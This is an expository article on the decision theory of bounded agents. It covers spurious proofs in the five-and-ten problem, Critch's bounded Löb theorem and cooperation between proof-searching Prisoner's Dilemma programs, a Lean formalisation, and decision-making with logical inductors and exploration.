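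This guarantee makes the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem harmless. A spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0 only adds the entry "at least 0", which makes no difference once the list contains "at least 10". A harmful proof would have to set an action's value too high, for instance by showing that taking the 5 yields at least 100. But then the agent would take the 5 and get 5 dollars, so PA would have proved something false. A malicious program that supplies the proofs, like the one in Slepnev's example, can harm this agent only by withholding good ones.

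The rule also contains an implicit chicken rule. Suppose the agent could prove that it will not take some action, early enough in its search to leave room for a slightly longer proof. The longer proof would show that this action yields at least a million dollars, because anything follows from a false premise. The agent would then be guaranteed a million dollars in a world that never pays that much, so no such early proof exists. PA can still prove what the agent does, because the agent's run is a finite computation, but a proof that traces the run has to cover the whole search and is therefore too long for the search to find. A program can therefore avoid the argument that made the ideal agents uncomputable.

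A modest limit on the proof search is enough for Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. The proofs of both payoffs are short no matter how long the agent runs, so the agent finds them and takes only box 2.

The agent chooses badly when an action's true payoff is hard to prove. If the branch that pays 10 contains a long, pointless calculation, the agent may prove only that taking the 10 yields at least 0, and so it takes the 5. A larger *t* fixes this failure, but a longer search can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the agent has proved that action *a*, which actually yields 10, yields at least 3. A few steps later, it proves that action *b* yields at least 5, which is exactly what *b* yields. It switches to *b* and gets 5 dollars less than it would have from *a*.

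The 1-dollar ticket on the distant digit of pi is a harder case. The agent can prove that buying yields at least −1 and declining at least 0, so it declines. Unlike Slepnev's three-step agent, it doesn't get stuck, because some lower bound is nearly always easy to prove. But it judges each action by the worst result it hasn't ruled out.

### Two programs that wait for each other

A limited search is tested differently when the payoff depends on another program that is also searching for proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program can read its opponent's source code and search for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and Formenti's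 group calls it DupocBot.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates, and what it proves is true. It is less clear what two copies do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It seems that such a proof would have to show that the first copy proves that the second copy proves that the first copy proves something, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain this regress, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

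The two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. The mathematician Andrew Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. At presentations to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, Critch and colleagues let the audience discuss the question for around five minutes, and about 95 percent predicted instead that the search would run out.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

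The theorem appears in Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It concerns a proof system S, such as PA with some conveniences added, and a statement p(*k*) about a number *k*. As before, □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols. In its simplest form, the theorem reads:

If S proves "for every *k*, □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*)", then there is a threshold K such that S proves "for every *k* greater than K, p(*k*)".

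Both "for every *k*" clauses are part of the statements S proves. The premise requires a single proof that covers all values of *k*, and the conclusion is that S also has a single proof of the result for all *k*. The premise only needs to hold for all *k* above some starting point.

The theorem makes four assumptions about the system and the length of its proofs:

- S can represent every computable function, as PA can.
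- S can write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, for example in binary. Traditional PA writes 5 as the successor of the successor of the successor of the successor of the successor of 0, which would make large numbers far too long.
- A proof in S may introduce abbreviations.
- There is a function E that limits the cost of checking a proof inside S. If φ has a proof of at most *n* symbols, S can prove that fact in at most E(*n*) symbols, and S can itself prove that this is so.

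In the general theorem, the premise may use any computable length f(*k*) instead of *k*, provided that f(*k*) eventually outgrows E(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E to be linear in real theorem provers, so that the work of checking a proof is at most a fixed multiple of its length. In that case, f only has to grow faster than log *k*, as *k* itself does.

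The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a length g(*k*) that grows faster than log *k*, but slowly enough that E(g(*k*)) stays far below *k*.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(*k*) that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most g(*k*) symbols, then p(*k*)".
2. Suppose that ψ(*k*) has such a proof. Then S can also prove, in at most E(g(*k*)) symbols, that it has one. These two proofs together yield a proof of p(*k*), with about log *k* further symbols to mention *k*. For large *k*, the total is below *k*.
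3. By the premise, p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. So if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most g(*k*) symbols, then p(*k*). But that is just what ψ(*k*) states, so S has now proved ψ(*k*) for every large *k*.
4. The argument so far is a single proof of fixed length. To get a proof of ψ(*k*) for a particular *k*, one only has to insert that number, at a cost of about log *k* symbols. For large *k* the result is shorter than g(*k*). So ψ(*k*) does have a proof of the required length, and p(*k*) follows.

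The argument depends on *k* being much larger than log *k*. A limit of one trillion symbols allows very long proofs, but the limit itself can be written in only 40 binary digits.

For two copies of DupocBot, let p(*k*) be "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". If p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so p(*k*) is true. S can verify this implication for all *k* from the source code. By the theorem, S proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, and since S is sound, both copies cooperate. The proof avoids the regress because it refers to itself through ψ instead of following each program's reasoning about the other.

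Critch argues that no program can defect at the last moment against DupocBot and still have DupocBot cooperate. Such a program defects, so a sound search of its source code finds no proof that it cooperates. This is a reply to the objection that either copy could do better by defecting at the last moment, because if the two run in separate rooms, one completes its proof before the other prints its answer, and printing "defect" then would have no causal effect on the first.

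The programs also don't have to be copies. In an older approach, due to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, programs compare source code and cooperate only if it matches, so adding a comment to one of two identical programs makes them defect. Critch proved cooperation for a much wider class, which he called G-fair agents. Such an agent has a limit *k* and provably cooperates if there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation with at most *k* + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ and the programs share no code.

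The same theorem can also produce mutual defection. Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only if it proves that the opponent will defect. It looks more generous, and it never exploits anyone. But two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when *k* is large. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, and by the theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

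### Which proofs are safe to act on

DupocBot tries to prove what its opponent will do, whereas the lower-bound agent tries to prove what would follow from its own action. Critch and colleagues also described programs of the second kind, such as CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and defects otherwise. The bounded theorem implies that CIMCIC cooperates both with its copy and with DupocBot for large *k*. It is safe for the same reason as the lower-bound agent. When it cooperates after proving the implication, it makes the first part true, so the second part must also be true.

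DIMCID has the opposite rule and defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". When *k* is large, it defects even against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this after Critch and colleagues had given cooperation as the answer to an exercise they marked as easy. Suppose that there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. A few more symbols turn it into a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the first part of that implication is false. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. Since a short proof of its defection would therefore make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists once *k* is large. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so for every opponent there is a limit above which DIMCID defects.

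This is the five-and-ten problem in a program that always halts, so limiting the search does not protect against spurious proofs. In addition to the limit, the agent has to act only on proofs about the action it goes on to take.

### A proof system on a computer

Critch and his later co-authors assumed that a suitable proof system existed and argued that real proof systems would meet their conditions. Duclaux and colleagues defined a particular system and proved that it meets the conditions, using the proof language Lean 4. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step. To trust the results, a reader has to examine ten definitions and rely on an existing library of formal logic, but doesn't have to follow the proofs.

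About 96,000 of those lines go to the fourth assumption, which concerns how much work it takes to check a proof inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows linearly with the proof's length. The Lean proof establishes a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only involves checking proofs whose length is at most a power of log *k*, and any fixed power of log *k* eventually falls far below *k*. The theorem guarantees that a threshold for cooperation exists but doesn't give its value, which may be very large. Even ignoring every constant, *k* must have about 109 binary digits before it exceeds the sixteenth power of its number of digits.

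The formalisation also settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look symmetric, so one would expect them to take opposite actions, and no opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it would have to be the one that defects. But the symmetry is incomplete, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, and a proof about one action might be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

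Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building the symmetry into the proof system. Their system is PA with one new constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. So DupocBot's search for a proof of cooperation and CupodBot's search for a proof of defection either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail at every limit *k*, and each program takes its default action.

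The answer holds for this system, but in one that fixed "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, corresponding proofs could differ in length, so the argument would not apply.

These results also don't come from running the programs. Searching every string of up to *k* symbols takes time that grows exponentially with *k*, and Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical. DupocBot is a real algorithm in the sense that it always halts, but it would take too long to run. Critch and colleagues pointed out that the theorem holds for any search order, and a version that tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish almost at once. They conjectured that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, but left building one as an open problem.

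### A failed search has no cheap certificate

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects because it finds no proof within its limit that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof that DupocBot defects. Each program therefore fails to prove a true statement about the other. Statements like these, which are true only because a proof search failed, are the main obstacle for agents that rely on a limited proof search.

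For any limit *k*, if a sentence has no proof of at most *k* symbols, S can prove this by checking and rejecting every candidate. Such a proof is enormously longer than *k*. One might hope that every failed search also has a proof that it failed of at most *k* symbols.

A program called AntiBot is a counterexample to this view. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

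1. If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search fails.
2. AntiBot therefore defects, and the sentence "AntiBot defects" is true.
3. Suppose that every failed search had a certificate of at most *k* symbols, showing that the program falls back on its default. For AntiBot, this certificate would be a proof of "AntiBot defects".
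4. But that is the very proof AntiBot was looking for, and step 1 showed that it doesn't exist. So some failed searches have no certificate that fits within the same limit.

AntiBot uses a chicken rule with a limited proof search. The same kind of rule helped the lower-bound agent, because it could never find an early proof that it would not take a given action. The rule protects an agent from proofs about its own choice, but it also prevents other agents with the same search limit from proving what that choice will be.

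AntiBot was built to fail, but the difficulty also arises in ordinary-looking matches. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, its proof search must fail because DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search of length *k* fails.

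S can easily prove that the two source codes are different, so if it also proved that they are the same, it would be inconsistent. To prove that no proof of sameness exists up to a given length, S therefore needs to prove that no proof of about that length ends in a contradiction. Let Con(*n*) be the sentence "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove in a single statement that Con(*n*) holds for all *n*. It can prove Con(*n*) for each particular *n*, because this is again a finite check. The length of the shortest such proof is what matters for DupocBot.

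Duclaux and colleagues show that the match depends on this length. If DupocBot finds its proof of cooperation within *k* symbols, then S proves Con(*n*) for an *n* only slightly below *k*, in only slightly more than *k* symbols. This is because a contradiction would let S prove anything in a few more lines, including that the two source codes are the same. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails can therefore be extended slightly to prove that S has no contradiction within *n* symbols.

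The known lower bound doesn't decide the question. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(*n*) needs at least *n* to the power ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. If ε were one half and *n* were a million, the bound would rule out only proofs shorter than a thousand symbols. For DupocBot, the relevant question is whether a proof of about a million symbols exists, and as far as the group knows, that is open.

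Both programs therefore cooperate if the certificate fits within the limit; otherwise, DupocBot defects against a cooperating opponent. Among twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. For a single table of results, the group assumed that no such certificate fits. It labelled this assumption a convention, and none of its theorems depends on it.

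Ideal agents can get around this obstacle by using a stronger proof system. PrudentBot, one of the modal agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition often requires proof that the opponent's search fails, so PrudentBot checks it in PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a program with a limit can't move to a stronger system, only to a larger limit. This is true if all the programs must search in the same system. A DupocBot that could also assume the consistency of S would need very few symbols to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and so would a DupocBot with a vastly larger limit than its opponent. In both cases, however, one program has an advantage over the other.

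A single agent can meet the same obstacle. In Fallenstein's problem with the middle prize, trying for the best prize succeeds unless PA proves that the agent will not try. Suppose that only proofs the agent has time to find count. To prove that trying succeeds, the lower-bound agent would have to show that a search as long as its own finds no such proof. Unless there happens to be a short way to show this, the agent takes the middle prize, as the ideal agent did.

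### How long a proof has to be

A theorem that holds "for large *k*" is of limited use to someone who has to choose *k*. Levine (2026) turns this into an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*, asking how much longer a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem may need to be than a proof of its premise. Suppose S proves □P → P in *k* symbols, with no limit on the proofs that □ refers to. The problem is to find the smallest function of *k* and the length of P that always gives enough symbols for S to prove P.

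A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The degree-16 result of Duclaux and colleagues bounds the resources needed to verify one proof inside another, which is the demanding part of the usual proof of Löb's theorem. Their result suggests that a polynomial bound for their system is achievable, but it doesn't supply the constants.

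Levine's first proposed case is the threshold above which two copies of DupocBot cooperate. For a particular proof system, one would first establish the "internal domination" that the bounded theorem requires, and then apply a "repaired cooperation argument". "Internal domination" probably refers to a step in Critch's proof where he notes that one length eventually exceeds another and proceeds as if S could prove this. That doesn't follow for arbitrary computable functions, since S may be unable to prove a true claim about how fast they grow. The theorem on G-fair agents relies on similar comparisons of length, so the repair may concern those comparisons, but the problem statement doesn't explain the repair.

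Levine also suggests starting more modestly, by running a limited proof search in a weak system for two given programs and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Repeating this for enough pairs could show whether that *k* grows polynomially with the length of the programs' code. These results would also show how far the theory is from an agent that someone could run.

### Nothing between a proof and no proof

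Even with an efficient search and a known threshold, the agent would learn only whether it had proved the required statement within its limit, which Levine calls a "binary distinction." Suppose DupocBot has watched an opponent cooperate in a million similar games, but the opponent's code is too complex for a short proof. DupocBot still defects, just as it would against a program that had always defected.

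Putting probabilities into the sentences the agent tries to prove doesn't help. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. For *q* of at least one half and a large *k*, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80 percent if *q* is 90 percent. But these probabilities describe the programs' random choices. If the opponent makes no random choices, its probability of cooperating is either 0 or 1, so proving that it is at least 90 percent is the same as proving that the opponent cooperates.

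The lower-bound agent has the same problem with the digit of pi. If the digit came from a fair ten-sided die, the agent could prove a bound on the ticket's expected payoff. But the digit is a fixed number, and within its limit the agent can prove only that it would lose at most a dollar by buying the ticket. If the ticket paid out on every digit except 7, most people would be even more willing to buy it, but the agent would still decline.

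## The view that probabilities should replace proofs

An agent could assign probabilities to the possible values of a distant digit of pi without calculating the digit, and it could use such probabilities to compare actions whose results it cannot prove. But the laws of probability require the agent to be logically omniscient, so it would have to be certain of the digit from the start.

The usual argument for those laws is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A limited reasoner can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who happens to know the digit can take money from anyone who doesn't, and only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the argument but limits the bookmaker, who must work out each day's bets in a reasonable time and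 be able to win without limit while risking only a limited sum. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such bookmaker can beat.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Each sentence φ has a share that is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share. This price changes from day to day, and ℙₙ(φ) is the price on day *n*.

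A slow "deductive process" supplies the facts. By day *n* it has produced a finite list of sentences, Dₙ, and it never removes a sentence from the list. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the aim as predicting what this proof search will decide well before it does.

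The bookmakers, called traders, are programs that place orders each day in response to the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A trader may hold shares in unsettled sentences, so its wealth is uncertain. On day *n*, we value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with Dₙ and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ is what the trader bought and sold on day *i*, including the cash it paid or received, each assignment W gives a possible net worth of W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, across all days and all assignments still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

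Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the deductive process lists the sentence, and gains 50 cents a day after that. It can therefore make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents together cost 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, they are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining assignment. A trader who could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market without knowing which of the two sentences is true.

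A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some program computes prices that satisfy this criterion.

### How a program finds the prices

The program has to set prices that allow for traders' reactions to them. This can be impossible if traders may react abruptly. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, there is no price at which buying and selling balance. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

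For a single continuous trader, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0. These trades cannot make a profit. A program can approximate these prices closely enough to keep the trader's total gains below a fixed limit.

To handle all efficient traders at once, the program combines them into one. It goes through a list of efficient traders and includes the first *n* on day *n*. Each trader has one version for every whole-number budget *b*, and the program scales down that version's orders before it can lose more than *b* dollars. The program then multiplies the orders of trader number *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds the results. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but more slowly. The prices prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market, so no trader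 on the list can exploit it.

The order of the list is arbitrary, and traders near the top start with far more influence than those further down. Both facts matter when an agent makes decisions.

### What the prices guarantee

An agent needs probabilities for facts it has no time to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run on larger inputs, and PA cannot prove the general rule. For each input *n*, PA can still prove "the output is 0, 1 or 2" by following the whole run. These proofs may be enormously long, but the sentences are easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* then tends to 1, however long its proof takes to find. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again.

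For facts without a usable pattern, the price tends to the frequency of similar facts. The standard example uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could calculate the *n*th of these digits by day *n*. If no efficient method can select a subset of these digits in which 7 appears more or less than a tenth of the time, the price of "the digit is 7" tends to 10 cents. A program can calculate the plain *n*th digit of pi in time, so the price of a claim about that digit tends towards the true answer.

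Prices are also calibrated. Of the sentences that cost about 80 cents on their day, 80 percent are true in the long run, provided that the proportion settles. If it never settles, it still keeps returning to around 80 percent.

Finally, a logical inductor learns its own prices. If the price of φₙ is 65 cents on day *n*, the price of "φₙ is priced between 60 and 70 cents on day *n*" will be close to 1 dollar once *n* is large. An agent that acts on prices depends on this, because a sentence about its action is a sentence about those prices. Self-reference does not prevent this. For sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents and stays so close to it that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

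### The agent that follows the prices

The obvious way to turn these probabilities into decisions is to take the action with the highest expected payoff, given that one takes it. If Aₙ is the agent's action on day *n* and Uₙ is its payoff, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes 𝔼ₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = *a*). Philosophers call this evidential decision theory because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the result.

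Both parts of this formula come from prices. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues compute the expected value of a payoff between 0 and 1 by dividing the range into *k* equal steps, adding up the prices of "the payoff is more than *i*/*k*" for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, and dividing the sum by *k*. Payoffs of 5 and 10 dollars only need to be rescaled to fit this range.

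If the price of ψ is 0, the division is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues then set every conditional probability to 1 because this simplifies their proofs. As a result, an action with probability 0 gets the highest expected payoff on the scale, so the agent takes it. The convention therefore works as a chicken rule, but only when the price is exactly 0.

### How a rich trader can keep the agent on 5 dollars

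Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and its payoff equals the bill it takes. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent takes the 5 every time, even though one would expect it to learn to take the 10.

The example relies on conditional contracts, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 1 cent and a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" costs 0.99 cents. The probability that the agent gets nothing, given that it takes the 10, is then 99 percent, and its expected payoff is at most 10 cents.

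A trader can support this estimate by buying one share of "takes the 10 and gets nothing" and selling 0.99 shares of "takes the 10". The sale pays for the purchase. If the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars, the trader loses 99 cents. If the agent takes the 5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

The failure then develops as follows:

1. The program sets prices in the usual way, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth.
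2. Each day this trader puts everything it has into conditional contracts. They push the expected payoff to 5 dollars if the agent takes the 5, and to about nothing if it takes the 10.
3. Other traders may bet the opposite way, but they are too poor to move these prices much.
4. The agent compares the two expected payoffs and takes the 5.
5. The contracts about the 5 turn out to be accurate. The condition of the other contracts never comes true, so they are void.
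6. The rich trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day.

Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process outputs each day's action and payoff before the next day. If the process is slower, the trader can use the same trick only on days that are far enough apart.

These prices still meet the logical induction criterion. A trader who knows that the 10 is worth 10 dollars can buy contracts that seem underpriced, but they never pay out. The criterion rules out unlimited gains, and no trader can gain from a mistake about something that never happens. The result resembles the spurious proofs that mislead proof-based agents, but it involves no proof, and the low estimate is false.

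Another theorem in *Logical Induction* does not rule this out. It shows that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives another logical inductor, for the old axioms together with ψ. All the guarantees therefore carry over to conditional probabilities, provided the enlarged set of axioms is consistent. If the agent takes the 5 on some day, PA can prove that it does. Adding "the agent takes the 10" then makes the axioms contradictory, and the guarantees no longer apply.

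Garrabrant's example shows what can happen, but another logical inductor may lead the same agent to take the 10 from the start. When a reader asked in the comments whether the rich trader was representative, someone replied that logical inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. They added that failures found this way probably correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and the criterion does not limit the wealth of a trader with bad opinions about untried actions.

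### Making the agent try everything

The standard fix is exploration, in which the agent takes a given action with a small probability ε, regardless of its expected payoff. A real program can use pseudorandom numbers for this, as long as traders cannot predict them.

With exploration, the rich trader loses money on its mistake. If ε is 1 in 100, the agent takes the 10 on about one day in 100, even while its estimate of the 10 is low. On those days the rich trader loses 99 cents on every contract, which go to whoever took the other side. Wealth moves to traders that value the 10 more highly until the price reflects their valuation. The agent then takes the 10 deliberately, and according to Garrabrant, it ends up doing so on all but a proportion ε of days.

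A fixed rate of exploration also prevents small pricing errors from becoming large when the price of "takes the 10 and gets nothing" is divided by the price of "takes the 10". The price of "takes the 10" cannot stay near 0 if the agent takes the 10 on one day in 100. An error of a hundredth of a cent in the price of "takes the 10 and gets nothing" can therefore shift the conditional probability by only about 1 percentage point. The error in the ratio disappears as the errors in the prices disappear.

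The agent has to carry out these experiments because the rich trader's contracts lose money only if the agent actually takes the 10. The reader who had asked about the rich trader suggested making the market believe that each action has a probability of at least ε, without the agent ever taking it, but this false belief would not make the trader lose any money. Garrabrant compares exploration to the chicken rule, but an exploring agent repeatedly takes actions it considers bad, while an agent with the chicken rule never has to carry out its threat.

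This costs at most 5 dollars per experiment when the choice is between two banknotes, but the agent can lose everything if one of the actions is ruinous. If it takes each action with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has about a 63 percent chance of taking the ruinous one within 1,000 decisions. A smaller ε only postpones this and also slows learning. Good evidence against the action doesn't help either, because the exploration rule, by design, does not depend on the agent's estimates.

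Garrabrant considered another problem more serious. An exploring agent can take the 10 because it expects more from it or because a random number determined the choice. The two cases may differ in how long the program runs and in how easily others can foresee the choice. Its experiments show what happens when it takes the 10 at random, which may not be what happens when it takes the 10 on purpose. This misleads the agent when, for instance, its payoff depends on a predictor no more powerful than itself.

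### Exploring less and less

One possible remedy for endless exploration is to let its rate fall to zero. Researchers took up this idea in 2017 under the name density-zero exploration. The agent would still experiment infinitely often, but the proportion of days it spends on experiments would approach zero.

The rate of experiments must not fall too fast. If the probability of an experiment on day *n* is 1/*n*², the expected number of experiments over all time is about 1.6, and the agent may well stop experimenting before the rich trader has lost much. If the probability is 1/*n*, the expected number grows without limit, though it reaches only about 14 after a million days. A trader who bets against the 10 every day will then keep losing forever.

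But a trader doesn't have to bet every day. Suppose the probability of an experiment on day *n* is 1/*n*. It first drops below 1/2 on day 3, below 1/4 on day 5, below 1/8 on day 9, below 1/16 on day 17, and so on. This list of days is infinite, but the expected total number of experiments on them is less than one. If a rich trader bets against the 10 only on these days, there is a good chance that no experiment ever falls on one of them, in which case the agent takes the 5 on every day of the list.

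Such a list exists for any rate that falls to zero. If the rate is easy to calculate, so is the list, and an efficient trader can use it. Raising the rate on the days of one list doesn't solve the problem, because the new rate must also fall to zero, so it has its own list. The agent's average payoff need not fall much, since days 3, 5, 9 and 17 belong to a sequence that soon becomes very sparse. But an agent's most important decisions may be just as rare.

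A falling rate of exploration also brings back the problem with division that a fixed rate avoided. As the agent takes the 10 less often, the price of "takes the 10" may approach 0. A logical inductor's errors also approach 0, but possibly more slowly. A tiny error in the price of "takes the 10 and gets nothing" can then be larger than the whole price of "takes the 10", so the conditional probability may be far off.

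### Giving the market what is already proved

Sam Eisenstat, whom Garrabrant and colleagues thank in *Logical Induction*, was the commenter who proposed a repair that does not use exploration. His inductor obeys propositional logic every day and gives probability 1 to everything already proved.

An ordinary logical inductor meets these conditions only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that, on day 17, has not yet learned how "and" works for the sentences φ and ψ. It gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 12 percent and ψ alone a probability of 1 percent. Without a cap, the conditional probability of φ given ψ would be the first number divided by the second, or 1,200 percent.

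In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff equals the bill by definition, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10 dollars" has a very short proof. An ordinary inductor also learns this, so the price of "takes the 10 but does not get 10 dollars" tends to 0. However, if the agent always takes the 5, the price of "takes the 10" also tends to 0. These limits don't determine the ratio of the two prices, and the rich trader exploits this.

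In Eisenstat's version, the price of "takes the 10 but does not get 10 dollars" is exactly 0 from the day of the proof. As long as "takes the 10" has a positive price, its expected payoff is exactly 10 dollars and no trader can change that, so the agent takes the 10 without experimenting.

Eisenstat regarded Garrabrant's problem as an illustration, because an agent doesn't need a logical inductor when it can prove what each action yields. He had doubts about carrying ideas over from proof-based agents to cases where the agent can't prove this.

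Suppose that every day the agent can buy a ticket for 1 dollar that pays 100 dollars if that day's Ackermann digit of pi is 7. The agent can prove that if it buys, it gains 99 dollars net if the digit is 7 and loses 1 dollar otherwise. Once these facts are in the market, the expected payoff of buying depends only on the probability of a 7, given that the agent buys. Buying is worthwhile if that probability is above 1 percent.

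A logical inductor guarantees that the unconditional probability of a 7 tends to 10 percent, but it doesn't guarantee this for the probability given that the agent buys. A rich trader can hold this conditional probability below 1 percent with contracts that become void whenever the agent declines. The agent then declines every day and never discovers that one ticket in ten would have won. One could add the assumption that the digit doesn't depend on the purchase, but the agent would need a reason to believe it, and such assumptions can be false in problems with predictors and copies.

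### What logical induction doesn't provide

Garrabrant and colleagues intended their algorithm as a theoretical model, not for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run but that resembles many practical ways of combining forecasts. Their algorithm is computable, but they call its running time "abysmal".

An agent facing a decision should ideally spend its time on the facts that bear on that decision. A logical inductor offers no obvious way to do this. It cannot concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, because each day it takes more traders and sentences into account. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that directs the computation and consults a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related, but they describe this as speculation. In the shorter account, they also concede that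 the way their algorithm revises its beliefs is not very transparent.

The agent also can't know when the prices have become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor over a theory such as PA, no program can calculate how long one must wait before the price of every provable sentence stays close to 1. Suppose that a program could. For any sentence φ, one could then do two things at once:

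- Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, φ is provable.
- Watch the price of φ. If it is still clearly below 1 after the calculated waiting time, φ is not provable.

One of the two must eventually give an answer, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below 1. The procedure would therefore decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, which no program can do.

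A logical inductor can be completely wrong on any given day. For example, it would still meet the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were set to 0, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a single day. The guarantees therefore concern infinite sequences of decisions and give an agent no assurance about one important choice on a particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing whether a cruder version would work in practice. It would cover a narrow subject, allow only very simple traders, and use standard approximation methods to find prices at which their orders roughly balance. This version would run faster, but the theorems would no longer apply to it. It would still have to price contracts on actions the agent never takes.

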